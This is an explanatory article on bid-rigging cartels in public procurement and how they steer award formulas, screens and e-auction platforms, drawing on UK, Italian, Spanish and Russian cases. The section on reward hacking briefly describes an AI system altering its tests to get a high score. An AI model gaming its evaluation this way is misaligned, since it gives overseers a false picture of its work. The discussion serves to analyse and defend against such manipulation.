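# Colluding bidders and automated evaluators in public procurement

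## How public buyers choose suppliers and how suppliers rig the choice

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by governments and other public bodies. Buyers usually invite several suppliers to compete for a contract, because a supplier that fears losing the work has a reason to offer a good price. Bid rigging removes that fear because suppliers that appear to compete agree in secret which of them will win, and the others lose on purpose. A group of firms that coordinate their bids in this way is called a cartel. Competition law forbids bid rigging, and many countries treat it as a crime.

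Much of the work of choosing suppliers and looking for collusion now follows fixed procedures. A formula may rank bids by price and quality marks, a statistical test may search old tenders for signs of a cartel, and some buyers have begun to give bids to language models, AI systems that read and write text. All of these are automated evaluators, meaning fixed procedures that score, rank or flag bids without case-by-case human judgment. A cartel that knows the procedure can tailor its bids to it.

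### A demolition tender in Coventry

In November 2017 Coventry University needed demolition work for its Civic Centre scheme. A cost consultant ran the tender for the university and invited five contractors to bid by 22 January 2018. *Supply of demolition and related services* (2023), a decision by the UK's main competition enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), records what happened next.

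Two of the five contractors, Scudder and Squibb, did not want the job. Instead of telling the university, each asked a third, DSM, for a price that would lose. On 18 January, after what the CMA infers was a telephone call, Scudder's director texted that he needed a figure, and a DSM employee replied "4.37m all in". The next day the same employee told Squibb's director to bid £3.994 million. When Squibb's director asked for a breakdown, DSM refused but gave the reassurance that Squibb would come third, nearly £350,000 behind DSM.

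| Bidder | Final bid | Part in the tender |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | £3,727,838 | Supplied the losing prices; won |
| Unnamed contractor | £3,881,460 | No finding against it |
| Squibb | £4,021,000 | Bid to lose |
| Unnamed contractor | £4,190,000 | No finding against it |
| Scudder | £4,832,295 | Bid to lose |

Squibb did come third. The consultant then sent it about thirty questions on its offer, which Squibb would have had trouble answering because it had not sent anyone to see the site. DSM drafted the answers and sent them as a PDF in case the original spreadsheet held traces of its author. The university awarded the contract to DSM.

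It is hard to say how much this cost the university, because the five bids don't show what DSM would have charged if it had expected all four rivals to compete. The nearest bid from outside the arrangement was £153,622 higher than DSM's, so on these figures DSM would have won without any help. Squibb similarly argued that simple cover bidding had no appreciable effect on competition. The CMA replied that the client did not know Squibb's bid was a sham and so lost the chance to seek a real one elsewhere, while DSM had less uncertainty about its rivals. The CMA seems right, though it did not put a figure on the loss.

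The tender was one of 19, together worth more than £150 million, for which the CMA fined ten firms almost £60 million.

### Award rules

An award rule is the procedure for choosing a winner from the submitted bids. The simplest is the lowest-price sealed-bid auction. Each supplier submits one price without seeing the others, and the supplier with the lowest acceptable price wins and is paid that price. Suppose the work would cost a firm *c*. If it bids *b* and wins with probability *P*(*b*), its expected profit is (*b* − *c*)*P*(*b*). A higher bid widens the margin but lowers the chance of winning, and the buyer's only protection against high bids is this lower chance of winning. Each rival that promises to lose weakens that protection. If all the rivals have promised to lose and the firm has dictated their prices, *P*(*b*) stays near 1 for any bid just below theirs.

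What then holds the price down is the reserve price, the highest price the buyer will accept, which some buyers keep secret.

Many buyers care about quality as well as price, so they run a scoring auction, in which the bid with the best combined score wins. In the simplest form, the score is *wQ* + (1 − *w*)*P*, where *Q* is the mark for quality, *P* now stands for the mark for price, and *w* is the weight on quality. In 2018, the University of Oxford used combined quality and price rankings to choose a contractor to demolish its Tinbergen Building. Erith won with a bid of £11.0 million, although another firm had offered £10.2 million. Erith had also arranged for a rival, McGee, to submit a bid meant to lose, and it filled in McGee's replies to the client's questions.

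A quality score gives a cartel more to coordinate, but cartels can rig quality as well as price. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) describes a firm that sent a competitor its own pricing document with instructions to bid 8% to 10% higher and to "go longer on your program", meaning to propose a longer schedule.

### What a cartel has to arrange

According to the bid-rigging guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025), colluding firms must agree on a course of action, and they commonly monitor one another and set up a way to punish those that deviate. In a tender, this means choosing the winner, making the other bids lose convincingly, and dealing with firms that break the agreement.

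The designated winner is the member that the cartel chooses in advance to win the contract. In bid rotation, members take turns winning, perhaps so that each ends up with contracts of about equal value. Members can also divide up the customers. Suppliers of galvanised steel water tanks, whom the CMA fined in 2016, marked each customer A, B or C according to who would "have" it. They also kept a common price guide. The designated winner could take an agreed percentage off the guide price, and the others a smaller percentage so that their bids would lose. Sometimes the designated winner is the firm that most needs the work. McGee's director told investigators that his firm had no work and was desperate for a job on London's South Bank, and he bought his rivals' cooperation.

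The other colluding suppliers could decline to bid, which the OECD calls bid suppression, but a tender with one bidder looks odd. So they submit cover bids, which are meant to lose but make the tender look competitive. A cover bid can be higher than the designated winner's, it can be too high for any buyer to accept, or it can contain terms that the buyer is known to refuse. It has to lose while still passing for an honest attempt, which is why Squibb wanted a breakdown and, later, thirty answers.

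A cartel's hardest problem is stopping its own members from cheating. The designated winner bids high, and every cover bidder knows roughly how high, so any of them could bid slightly less and take the contract. If cheating ends the arrangement for good, loyalty pays as long as *G* ≤ *δV*/(1 − *δ*), where *G* is the gain from cheating once, *V* is the value of membership in each later round, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to a pound one round from now. Frequent, predictable tenders raise *δ* by bringing the next round closer, and the OECD lists both frequency and predictability among the conditions that help cartels. Such tenders also let the other members punish a cheat by bidding in earnest for the contracts set aside for it.

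Side payments make it easier to keep colluding bidders loyal. The designated winner may compensate the losers in cash, through subcontracts, or by paying invoices for work that nobody did. According to McGee's director, the firm paid £600,000 to one rival and £500,000 to another over the South Bank job, with the first sum paid in three instalments between December 2015 and May 2017 against invoices for "temporary steelwork". Firms could also offset smaller debts against each other. The CMA found a text in which Erith's director proposed to invoice Scudder for one cover bid less what Erith owed for another: "75 less 35 is 40k?" A Scudder employee kept a notebook of such balances, which he described as a scorecard.

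No court would enforce these debts, and the firms quarrelled over them. For a Metropolitan Police site at Hendon, where the client was the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, the contractor Cantillon had agreed to pay Scudder £20,000, but Scudder's notebook recorded £50,000. Cantillon's director said he eventually refused to pay anything because a contractor outside the deal had forced his price down. The firms still colluded again. In the summer of 2017, four years after Hendon, Scudder submitted another cover bid for Cantillon, somewhat reluctantly. A cartel can evidently survive inconsistent records of what its members owe when they expect to deal with each other again.

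### Choosing a winner and flagging a cartel

The award rule worked correctly in Coventry, where DSM's price was the lowest of the five. Two of the prices were false, but detecting that is the separate job of a screen, a statistical test or trained model that flags bids or firms as possibly collusive.

An award rule needs only the bids in one tender, and buyers generally publish the criteria in advance so that suppliers know what to offer. A screen, the other kind of evaluator, compares many tenders, often years after the contracts were signed. As the CMA points out, officials running a single tender may have no reason to suspect a careful cover bid. The pattern may appear only across several buyers, and finding it requires records of the losing bids, which the UK does not collect centrally.

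Competition authorities are more secretive about screens than buyers are about award rules. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), many do not announce that they use screens because they fear cartels would adjust their bids. Others publicise their use, hoping to frighten firms into confessing. The secrecy has limits, since most of the methods come from published academic work.

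South Korea's BRIAS is a simple screen for bid rigging. Since 2006 it has collected data on public contracts above a certain value and scored each for the likelihood that the bids were rigged. The score rises when one company wins very often, when there are few bidders, when many bids exceed the buyer's estimate, when the buyer used a non-competitive procedure, and when there is a large gap between the winning and losing bids. Officials weighted these factors using past cases. For years BRIAS produced so many high scores that investigators struggled to pick cases from them. The Korean authority finished overhauling the system in 2018. Of the 16 cases it investigated and sanctioned with the system's help up to 2021, 13 date from 2018 or later.

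BRIAS's problem was probably false positives, which are competitive firms that a screen wrongly flags. Even an accurate screen produces many false positives when cartels are uncommon. If 20 of 1,000 firms collude and a screen judges 90% of each group correctly, it catches 18 colluders and wrongly passes two, which are false negatives. It also flags 98 of the 980 honest firms, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong.

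For this reason among others, a flag normally starts an inquiry but does not settle it. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, observe that successful prosecution in the United States seems to require evidence that the firms overtly communicated, a standard that unusual prices rarely meet. In the demolition case, the evidence was texts, emails and notebooks. Scudder's group had itself approached the CMA for leniency, a reduced penalty in return for reporting a cartel, in the month the investigation began.

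### The size of the problem

Estimates of the overcharge, the amount by which a cartel raises prices above the competitive level, vary widely. Research that the OECD cites puts it at 10% to 20% for a typical cartel and up to 60% for bid rigging. Connor's survey *Cartel overcharges*, which gathers 2,041 estimates from more than 700 studies and court decisions, reports a median of 23% for cartels of all kinds. It also finds that overcharges are a quarter lower in bid rigging than in price fixing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bid rigging raises prices most. Correcting for bias in such collections lowers the typical estimate to about 16%. The CMA's working figure of 20% is plausible and perhaps a little high.

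The CMA uses this to estimate the national cost of bid rigging. The UK spends about £400 billion a year on public procurement. With a 20% overcharge, the CMA estimates that taxpayers lose about £1 billion a year if cartels rig 2% of that spending and £3.5 billion if they rig 5%. (The same inputs give £1.3 billion and £3.3 billion if the overcharge is treated as a markup on the competitive price.) The weakest input is the share of spending that is rigged, which the CMA assumes because nobody has measured it.

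Most cartels probably escape notice. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) used a method from ecology to estimate that authorities discover fewer than one in five. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was about a tenth of the population. Ormosi treated European Commission cartel cases from 1985 to 2005 as the catches. Each firm has a history, such as caught, not caught, caught, not caught, and Ormosi estimated the rates of survival and capture that make the observed histories most likely. Firms that were never caught are missing from the data and are presumably harder to catch, so the true rate of discovery is likely to be even lower.

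Bid rigging makes up a growing share of the cartels that authorities uncover. Its share of cartel decisions rose from 34% in 2021 to 47% in 2024, according to OECD data from 60 jurisdictions reported by the CMA. Annual figures in the OECD's ten-year review of enforcement imply that the total number of cartel decisions fell by about 14% over those three years. If the two series cover much the same authorities, the number of bid-rigging decisions still rose by nearly a fifth. In a smaller count by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Global cartel fines see dramatic drop*, price fixing was narrowly ahead of bid rigging in 2024, at 47% of decisions. These figures can't show whether firms are rigging more tenders or authorities are getting better at finding them.

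### Reward hacking and the outside opponent

AI developers face a related problem called reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, a program scored on whether it passes tests might alter the tests. The usual example involves a single system, which its developers own, can examine, and can retrain when they discover the behavior.

A cartel is outside the system that evaluates its bids, so the buyer cannot inspect its members' reasoning or retrain them and has to rely on what they choose to submit. The members also control several inputs at once. In Coventry, DSM wrote one of the five bids and set the price level of two more, so any evaluator that compared the bids with one another would have been partly comparing DSM with itself. Here, a coalition means any set of inputs under joint control, whether they come from separate firms,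 shell companies or AI agents.

Some cartel members collude again after they are caught. Ormosi's method depends on this, since it needs a good number of firms that authorities have caught more than once. Exclusion from British public contracts lasts five years at most, and a firm that returns can learn from the published decision which evidence exposed it.

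## Award formulas that a group of bidders can steer

Some award rules give losing bids more influence than they had in Coventry, where the university would have chosen the same winner without reading them. Under these rules, the buyer calculates an average or other benchmark from all the bids and judges each bid against it, so a coalition with enough bids can move the benchmark.

### The average-bid auction

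Public buyers worry about bids that are too low, because a contractor that has underpriced a job may do it badly or abandon it. A private client can reject such a contractor, but officials with the same freedom could use it to favour their friends, so the law often requires them to follow a mechanical rule instead. One such rule is the average-bid auction, in which the bid closest to a calculated average wins, even if others are lower.

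Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, studied the Italian version, which was compulsory for almost all public contracts below €5 million until June 2006. Buyers in China, Japan, Florida and New York State have used others. Italian firms offered a discount on a published reserve price, so a higher discount meant a lower price. The buyer then took four steps:

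1. Rank the discounts and set aside the highest 10% and the lowest 10%.
2. Take the mean of the rest, *A1*.
3. Take the mean of those remaining discounts that are above *A1*. This is *A2*.
4. Award the contract to the highest discount strictly below *A2*.

Suppose 50 firms offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. Setting aside the five lowest and five highest leaves discounts of 6% to 45%, which average 25.5% (*A1*). Of these, the discounts above *A1* run from 26% to 45% and average 35.5% (*A2*). The firm offering 35% wins and is paid 65% of the reserve price. In a lowest-price auction, the firm offering 50% would have won and been paid 50% of the reserve price.

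A single firm can't do much to this result, but ten can do a great deal:

| Bids that change | *A1* | *A2* | Winning discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 35.5% | 35% |
| The 1% bidder rebids 44.5% | 26.5% | 36.4% | 36% |
| The ten lowest bidders rebid between 44% and 45% (mean 44.5%) | 34.0% | 42.1% | 42% |
| As above, but one of the ten rebids 41.5% | 33.9% | 41.6% | 41.5% |

The ten bids have such a large effect because they influence both averages. They raise the first average, which excludes middling discounts from the second, and they make up nearly half of the second average. In the third row, though, the contract goes to bidder 42, who is not one of the ten. The group also has to position its designated winner's bid correctly, which is hard to do. Moving one bid down to 41.5% lowers *A1* to just under 34%, which brings the 34% bid back into the second average and lowers *A2*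 by half a point, so a designated winner that had bid just over 42% would have lost.

Real groups don't see the other bids in advance, but they can often guess them. In the city of Turin, most discounts fell between 17% and 18%, and defendants later said that everyone in the market knew this. Conley and Decarolis show how seven coordinated bids could beat 43 independent ones in that range. One of the seven offers a discount of 18.1% and the other six offer 56%. Step 1 sets aside five of those six. The remaining 56% bid raises *A1* above 18% even if every outsider bids only 17%, so no outsider's bid counts towards *A2*. The 18.1% bid is then the highest one below *A2* and is certain to win.

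The same coalition of seven also upsets an equilibrium that would otherwise be very bad for the buyer. If each firm really submits a single bid and they all offer a 10% discount, both averages are 10%, and a firm that drops to 0% wins because its bid is the only one strictly below *A2*. The same is true at any discount above zero. At zero, nobody can go lower, and a firm that goes higher eliminates itself. So every firm asks for the full reserve price, and the buyer draws lots to choose the winner.

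With 50 bidders and a reserve price of €300,000, each bid in that lottery brings in €6,000 on average, so a firm with seven bids can expect €42,000. But if the firm raises one bid slightly above zero and the other six a little higher, it wins outright and collects almost the whole €300,000. It needs five bids for the trimming to remove, one to survive it, and one to win. In general, the smallest coalition that can do this has two members plus 10% of the number of bidders.

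### The Turin cartels

Italian rules allowed each firm one bid. Firms got round this by forming cartels and by creating shills, nominally separate firms that they controlled and used to submit extra bids. A shill had to have a different majority shareholder from its parent and meet financial and technical requirements, so setting one up cost money. In Turin, the mothers, sisters or wives of the convicted men often owned and managed the shills on paper.

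Bruno Bresciani, who received a seven-year sentence in 2008 for rigging 94 auctions and for related crimes, blamed competitors from southern Italy. He said "they used to come with 20, 30 or 40 bids" and set the averages, so the local firms organised in response. As a defendant, he had reason to blame others, but the incentive he described was real.

The court found that 8 cartels with 95 member firms had rigged the 276 roadwork auctions that the city held between 2000 and 2003. The court had confessions, as well as phone calls and emails that the police had recorded for almost three years. The 95 firms were about an eighth of the bidders but won 184 of the auctions, or two-thirds.

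The bidders called the extreme discounts in their plans "supporting bids". In one auction with 56 bidders, nearly everyone offered a discount of about 18%. The nine highest discounts were far above the rest and had no chance of winning, but several came from the cartel whose designated winner took the contract with a bid at the edge of the main cluster. The cartels mostly competed with one another, and some pushed the average discount up while others pushed it down. When their efforts cancelled out, an independent firm bidding 17% or 18% could win.

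Conley and Decarolis could try out two tests for coordination in Turin because the court had established who belonged to which cartel. The entry test counts how often several members of a suspected group bid in the same auction, since a group needs many bids to steer the average. It then compares the count with those of many other groups of firms with the same mix of size, distance from the site and legal qualifications. In the largest cartel, up to 16 members entered the same auction. At least 95% of the comparison groups never had more than ten members in the same auction.

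The bid test measures how far a group moves the average. It recalculates *A1* without the suspected group's bids, does the same for comparable groups of firms that bid in the same auctions, and checks whether the suspected group's result is extreme. An extreme result in one auction could be chance, so the test adds up the results over two, four, six or eight auctions.

The bid test caught six of the eight cartels. One that it missed had rarely coordinated its bids and received lighter penalties from the court. The other, a more worrying miss, had 19 members, of which only five ever won. These five bid near the middle of the range and often entered together, while the supporting bidders changed from auction to auction. The procedure tested the four members that bid together most often, all of them frequent winners whose bids looked normal. Conley and Decarolis call their tests somewhat "inspector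 proof", meaning that a cartel could escape them only by giving up some of the benefit of coordinating. This cartel seems to have escaped while giving up little of that benefit, although examining all its members in single auctions often did expose it.

False positives were fairly rare. In their *Web Appendix*, Conley and Decarolis assembled groups of firms outside the convicted cartels that resembled each cartel in size, location and qualifications. The entry test wrongly flagged no more than 2% of the groups resembling six of the cartels, and 8% and 9% of those resembling the other two. The bid test wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of groups when it combined four or more auctions.

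### Who gained and who lost

Conley and Decarolis then applied the tests to 802 average-bid auctions that local governments in northern Italy held between 2005 and 2010, where nobody had proved collusion. They built candidate groups from firms that shared owners or managers, exchanged subcontracts or bid jointly. Of 49 candidate groups, the entry test flagged 42, and the bid test flagged five of those 42. These five groups won 333 of the 802 auctions, and in 34% of the auctions at least five members of one of them bid.

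The collusion may have saved the buyers money. The average winning discount was 13.4%, whereas the equilibrium with one bid per firm has a discount of zero. On an average reserve price of €312,000, the difference is about €42,000 per auction. The coalitions pushed discounts up because they were competing to influence the average.

In a typical auction with 51 bidders, 17 of them in detected groups, coordination reduced an independent firm's expected revenue by about a quarter relative to the equilibrium without coordination. The firm's chance of winning fell from 1.96% to about 1.7%, and if it won, it earned 13.4% less than the reserve price.

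The €42,000 saving is not enough to support Conley and Decarolis's conclusion that authorities should not punish such coordination automatically. The saving exists only in comparison with an equilibrium in which the buyer gets no discount, and a buyer who expects that outcome can choose a different rule. In 232 lowest-price auctions for similar roadworks in the same regions, the average winning discount was 28.9%. Buyers in the average-bid auctions therefore paid about 22% more relative to the reserve price, though the two sets of buyers and contracts may have differed in other ways. The average-bid rule is also poor at selecting the firm that can do the work most cheaply. In the lowest-price auctions, firms further from the site offered smaller discounts, as expected given their higher costs, but the average-bid auctions did not show this pattern.

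### Relative price scores and decoy bids

A scoring auction can have the same weakness without using an average. Many buyers give the cheapest bid full marks for price and scale the others against it. Suppose price is worth up to 50 points, calculated as 50 × lowest price ÷ the bidder's price, and quality is worth up to 50. Prices are in thousands of pounds.

| Bidder | Price | Quality points | Total without C | Total with C |
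|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 120 | 38 | 79.7 | 63.0 |
| C | 60 | 0 | – | 50.0 |

Bidder A narrowly beats bidder B until bidder C enters. C loses, but its bid changes the scoring benchmark, so B wins. The buyer now pays £120,000 instead of £100,000, although A's and B's bids are the same as before. If B controls C, then C's bid is a decoy, a cover bid that loses because it is too cheap and too low in quality rather than too expensive.

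Let *L* be the lowest price in the tender. A's lead on price is 50*L*(1/100 − 1/120), or *L*/12 points, and B's lead on quality is 8 points. A wins only if *L* is above 96, so a decoy bid slightly more than 4% below A's price is enough for B to win. One quality point is worth £2,400 under the formula when *L* = 100, and £4,000 when *L* = 60. The decoy therefore raises the value placed on quality, which helps whichever bidder offers higher quality at a higher price.

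A bid of 60 with no quality points would probably attract attention, and many buyers would reject it for failing a minimum technical standard. But C could bid 95 with 25 quality points, which looks like an ordinary mediocre bid. C would then score 75, and B would beat A by 77.6 to 77.5. This is difficult to arrange because B has to guess A's price and quality marks quite closely. A much cheaper decoy would change the winner in more contests, but it would be easier to spot and might win by mistake if its quality marks were too good. Any ranking that scales entries against each other, including some leaderboards for AI systems, is sensitive to decoys in this way.

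### Spain's road-maintenance cartel

Buyers can try to exclude abnormally low bids before they score the rest. But if they base the cutoff on the average bid, a coalition can steer the cutoff as well.

Spain's public works ministry used such a formula in tenders to maintain the national road network. Price counted for 70% of the score until 2016 and 60% afterwards, with technical quality making up the rest. Before scoring, the ministry excluded any bid with an abnormally high discount unless the bidder could show that it could do the work for that price. In the early contracts, the threshold was the average discount plus five percentage points, so if the average was 20%, a bid with a discount above 25% was classed as abnormal. In the tenders under investigation, no bid classed as abnormal went on to win.

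The CNMC's *Resolución Expediente S/0013/19, Conservación Carreteras* (2021), a decision by Spain's competition authority, describes how twelve firms exploited the threshold. They won 71 of the 101 tenders held between 2014 and 2018, worth €531 million, and the authority fined them €61.28 million. Their executives referred to meetings as "coffee" in emails and kept no minutes. Much of what the authority knows about the group's rules comes from Aceinsa, a member that applied for leniency the day after inspectors finished searching its offices.

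Before each batch of tenders, the cartel gave every member the same number of points instead of designating a winner for each contract. Members spent their points by offering discounts. Deeper discounts used more points, and no member had enough to compete seriously for the whole batch. Every member had to bid in every tender, so a member that didn't want to spend points on a tender submitted a cover bid. Members called serious bids "high shots" and cover bids "low shots".

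For a batch of 13 tenders in 2016, each firm could offer more than 25% in at most five tenders and had 200 points to use on them. A discount of *d*% used (*d* − 25)³ + *d* points, so 26% used 27 points, 28% used 55 and 30% used 155. A firm could make five bids at about 27.3%, or one at 30% and one more just over 25%. The cubic term was meant to prevent the spiral of ever deeper discounts that the firms feared. Aceinsa's actual bids fit the rules it described. It exceeded 25% in exactly five of the 13 tenders and used about 156 points in total.

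This limit on deep discounts worked together with the ministry's threshold. Inspectors found a handwritten note at Audeca, another member, that planned three high bids of about 26% and six low bids of 10% to 13% for a batch of nine tenders in 2014. If all twelve members did the same, the average tender would get four serious bids and eight cover bids from the cartel. The real proportion of members to outsiders was roughly 12 to 18. If the serious bids are at 26%, the cover bids at 12%, and 18 outsiders offer 24% on average, the average discount is 21.1% and the threshold is 26.1%, just above the cartel's serious bids. If all twelve members had bid 26%, the threshold would have been 29.8%.

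An outsider that offered a 28% discount would therefore have been the lowest bidder but ineligible to win. A cartel member that offered 28% would also have been eliminated. Holding members to moderate discounts protected their margins and kept them below the elimination threshold, which their own cover bids had lowered.

Of 3,073 technically valid bids, the ministry excluded 399 as abnormally low, and 354 of these came from outsiders. The threshold eliminated 19% of outsiders' bids and 4% of the cartel's. These rates are a fairer comparison than the CNMC's preferred figure, that outsiders made 89% of the excluded bids, because outsiders also made most of the bids overall. Some of the gap exists because cover bids are never low enough to be excluded. But even if only a third of the cartel's bids were serious, its 45 exclusions would be about 12% of those, still well below the outsiders' rate.

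Several firms argued that they could not have steered the threshold because it had caught some of their own bids. The authority replied that the members had agreed on ranges and formulas, not exact prices, and could not know what outsiders would offer. That seems sufficient, because a coalition with fewer than half of the bids can shift an average considerably even if it cannot predict the exact result.

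The ministry changed the threshold twice during these years. From July 2014 it counted only one bid from each corporate group when calculating the average. Before that, a group with several subsidiaries could influence the average on its own, which the administrative tribunal for public contracts held to be discrimination against other bidders. The change stopped companies from using their own subsidiaries in this way, but it did not address agreements between separate companies.

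From March 2016, the ministry excluded bids more than one standard deviation from the mean when it calculated the average, and set the threshold 2.5 points above the new average. In the example above, the standard deviation would be five or six points, so the ministry would have excluded the eight cover bids at 12%. The cartel responded by moving its cover bids closer to the rest. In the first batch of 2016, most cover bids were between 21% and 23%.

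| Year | Valid bids | Excluded as abnormally low | Of which from the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 689 | 119 | 11 |
| 2015 | 530 | 110 | 8 |
| 2016 | 813 | 80 | 3 |
| 2017 | 822 | 84 | 21 |
| 2018 | 219 | 6 | 2 |

The second rule change seems at first to have made no difference to who was excluded, since the cartel lost only three bids in 2016. By 2017 the cartel's advantage was shrinking, which the CNMC attributes to the narrowing gap between its high and low bids. A cover bid close to the average counts towards it but can't move it very far. The change therefore reduced the cartel's power over the threshold, but only after a year, and it didn't end the agreement.

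### Sharing the technical proposal

From 2019 the Spanish ministry gave technical quality 49% of the score, but firms in the cartel had already cooperated on that part too. In October 2014, two days before the deadline for a road-maintenance contract near Madrid, Ferroser, a cartel member, sent material to Audeca for its technical proposal.

In a larger case, Spain's competition authority fined six builders €203.6 million for sharing the technical parts of their bids. Such sharing weakens competition even when firms set their own prices. If two rivals submit largely the same proposal, the buyer can't separate them on quality and loses the independent ideas it was trying to reward. The rivals also split the cost of preparing the document, which gives them an advantage over any outsider who has to write one alone.

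The builders have challenged their penalties. In July 2026 the Audiencia Nacional, the court that hears appeals against the authority's decisions, rejected an appeal by Acciona in what appears to be this case, according to Economía Digital's *La Audiencia Nacional rechaza el recurso de Acciona* (2026).

### Rules that are harder to steer

The decoy problem has the simplest solution, which is to score each bid without reference to the others. The buyer could announce that each quality point is worth £2,400 and choose the bid with the lowest price after subtracting the value of its quality. B's eight extra points would then be worth £19,200, less than the extra £20,000 it charges, so A would win whatever C did. The drawback is that the buyer has to decide what quality is worth before seeing any bids. Relative formulas are attractive partly because they spare officials this decision, but they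 leave it to the bidders instead. Absolute scoring also offers no protection against an ordinary cartel in which everyone except the designated winner bids high.

Formulas based on averages are harder to fix. If more bids are trimmed, a coalition needs more bids to manipulate the average. A median would resist extreme bids even better, but it still moves when bids cross from one side of it to the other. In the example with 50 bidders, moving the ten lowest bids to around 44% shifts the median from 25.5% to 35.5%. Where bids cluster tightly, a tiny shift is enough to change the winner. In the 802 Italian auctions, the winning discount was on average only 0.24 percentage points above the next one down.

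Awarding to the lowest price makes supporting bids useless. Italy moved some auctions to this method between 2006 and 2011, when European Union rules restricted average-bid auctions. Average-bid auctions had an average of 51 bidders, compared with seven in lowest-price auctions. Conley and Decarolis found that about half of the 1,482 firms that were qualified and near enough to take part in the new lowest-price auctions never did. Of these, 159 belonged to groups that the entry test had flagged, and some looked like shills. For example, some pairs of firms shared a street address and had almost always bid together, but only one firm in each pair kept bidding.

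However, most of the firms that disappeared were not in any detected group, and they tended to be smaller than those that stayed. Many were probably real businesses that could not match the new prices. Their exit may be efficient, but it causes political problems and leaves fewer firms for an ordinary cartel to coordinate. In 2011, Italy again allowed average-bid auctions for all contracts below €5 million, and patterns consistent with coordinated groups returned.

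Lowest-price auctions also bring back the original worry about contractors that can't finish the job. The usual protection is a guarantee, under which a bank or insurer pays the buyer if the contractor withdraws or defaults. The bank or insurer has to check the contractor's finances, and contractors include its fee in their bids. Small firms may not be able to get a guarantee. Guarantees are probably worth the expense for large contracts, but for a small paving job the checks could cost more than they save.

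A third approach is to choose the formula at random after the bids are in, so that bidders don't know it when they bid. Conley and Decarolis list Colombia among the users of average-bid auctions, and it has used digits of the official exchange rate to pick among several formulas. Bidders can't influence the exchange rate, and officials can't rig the choice because anyone can check the rate afterwards.

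How well a random draw works depends on which formulas are in it. If every formula is some kind of average, a coalition can spread its bids so that one is well placed under each, and a firm with seven bids has more chances than a firm with one. Including the lowest price deters collusion more, because a supporting bid might then win. For the seven bidders in Turin, suppose the work costs 75% of the reserve price. The coalition then earns 6.9% of the reserve price if it wins with a discount of 18.1%, but loses 31% if it wins with a discount of 56%. If it wins under every other formula, it loses money on average once the lowest price has more than about an 18% chance of being drawn.

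That calculation assumes that the winner has to do the work. A shill with no assets can refuse to sign, so the draw also needs to be backed by guarantees. The draw deters only supporting bids that are priced too low. A coalition large enough to pull the average discount down with small discounts, as the Spanish firms did, runs no risk of winning with those bids under any formula that favours low prices. In some tenders, the draw will also pick a formula that makes the buyer pass over the best offer.

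## Rigging the electronic tendering platform

Governments increasingly run their tenders on electronic platforms. A platform checks who is bidding, opens and closes the auction, ranks the prices, and records when each bid arrived and from which internet connection. It can reject an incomplete bid, and it can draw a secret reserve price at random so that no official can leak it. This prevents some older forms of rigging, such as accepting a late bid or deliberately losing a rival's envelope. Newer forms exploit the order in which the platform carries out its steps, or the information that bidders and officials give it.

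### The battering ram

Russian buyers publish a reserve price, called the "initial maximum price", and firms in an open electronic auction bid it down while seeing one another's bids. Officials check many of the supporting documents only after the bidding ends. If the lowest bidder's documents fail this check, the contract goes to the next bidder in line.

Three firms can exploit this order with a scheme that Russia's competition authority, the Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS), calls ramming, after the battering ram. Two of them undercut each other until the price is far below the cost of the work. Honest firms see no profit left and stop bidding. In the last seconds, the third firm offers slightly less than the reserve price or the lowest honest offer still standing. The first two then turn out to have faulty documents or refuse to sign, so the third gets the contract.

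Suppose the reserve price is 100 and two honest firms could do the work for 80 and 85. In normal competition, they would bid the price down to about 85, where the higher-cost firm drops out. If the rams bid the price down to 20 in the first few minutes, neither honest firm makes an offer, and the third cartel member can win at 99.

One apparent target was the Audit Chamber, which audits the Russian state's spending. According to FAS Russia's *Moscow OFAS opened a case on collusion at an auction*, seven bidders qualified for an August 2016 auction for work on one of the chamber's information systems. Two of them cut the price by 93.98%, to roughly 220,000 roubles. During an additional bidding period, a third firm offered 3,649,999.99 roubles, less than 1% below the reserve price. The two low bidders had left out required documents. The chamber and one of the bidders complained, and the Moscow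 office of the FAS opened a case against the three firms.

In another auction, an honest firm stayed in and still lost. FAS Russia's *The “ramming” pattern allowed an Orenburg firm to unlawfully win procurement* concerns a university cleaning contract with a reserve price of just over 2 million roubles. Two firms cut the price by 78% with deliberately invalid bids, and a third firm beat the honest firm's offer by 0.05%. The regional office found that the three had formed a cartel.

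An honest firm that recognises a ram can ignore the leaders and offer the lowest price at which it would still make money. The third member then has to beat that price, which removes much of the scheme's profit. But the honest firm has to guess whether a third member is waiting. If nobody is, a low offer gives up profit needlessly. Extending the auction after every new offer would help, because the honest firm could wait and answer a last-second bid.

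A ram's bid, like the decoy in a scoring auction, changes who wins even though it loses. Rejecting the bid afterwards doesn't bring back the firms that dropped out because of it.

### Rejecting bids earlier, or making rejection expensive

The obvious remedy is to check the documents before the price phase, so that only firms able to take the contract can affect the price. However, this lets officials exclude firms before anyone has seen their prices, and some officials already misuse paperwork. Charankevich's *Bid Manipulation in Open Procurement Auctions* models an official who disqualifies a favoured bidder's rivals during an electronic auction's evaluation stage. The Russian authority has complained of "traps" that buyers set to reject bidders on formalities. In its announcement *ФАС предложила кардинально улучшить Закон о контрактной системе* (ФАС России, 2020), it reported that it had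 considered more than 66,100 procurement complaints in 2019 and found 44% of them justified.

Alternatively, the buyer could reopen the price phase among the remaining firms whenever it rejects the lowest bidders. A ram would then only delay the tender, although anyone willing to lose could delay any tender this way.

Russia has changed several rules relevant to ramming, though none seems to target it. Since January 2022, only firms with a record of completed contracts can bid for work worth more than 20 million roubles. According to ФАС России (2021), the required experience is at least 20%, presumably of the new contract's value. A newly created shell company would fail this test, but the Orenburg and Audit Chamber contracts were both far below the 20-million-rouble threshold.

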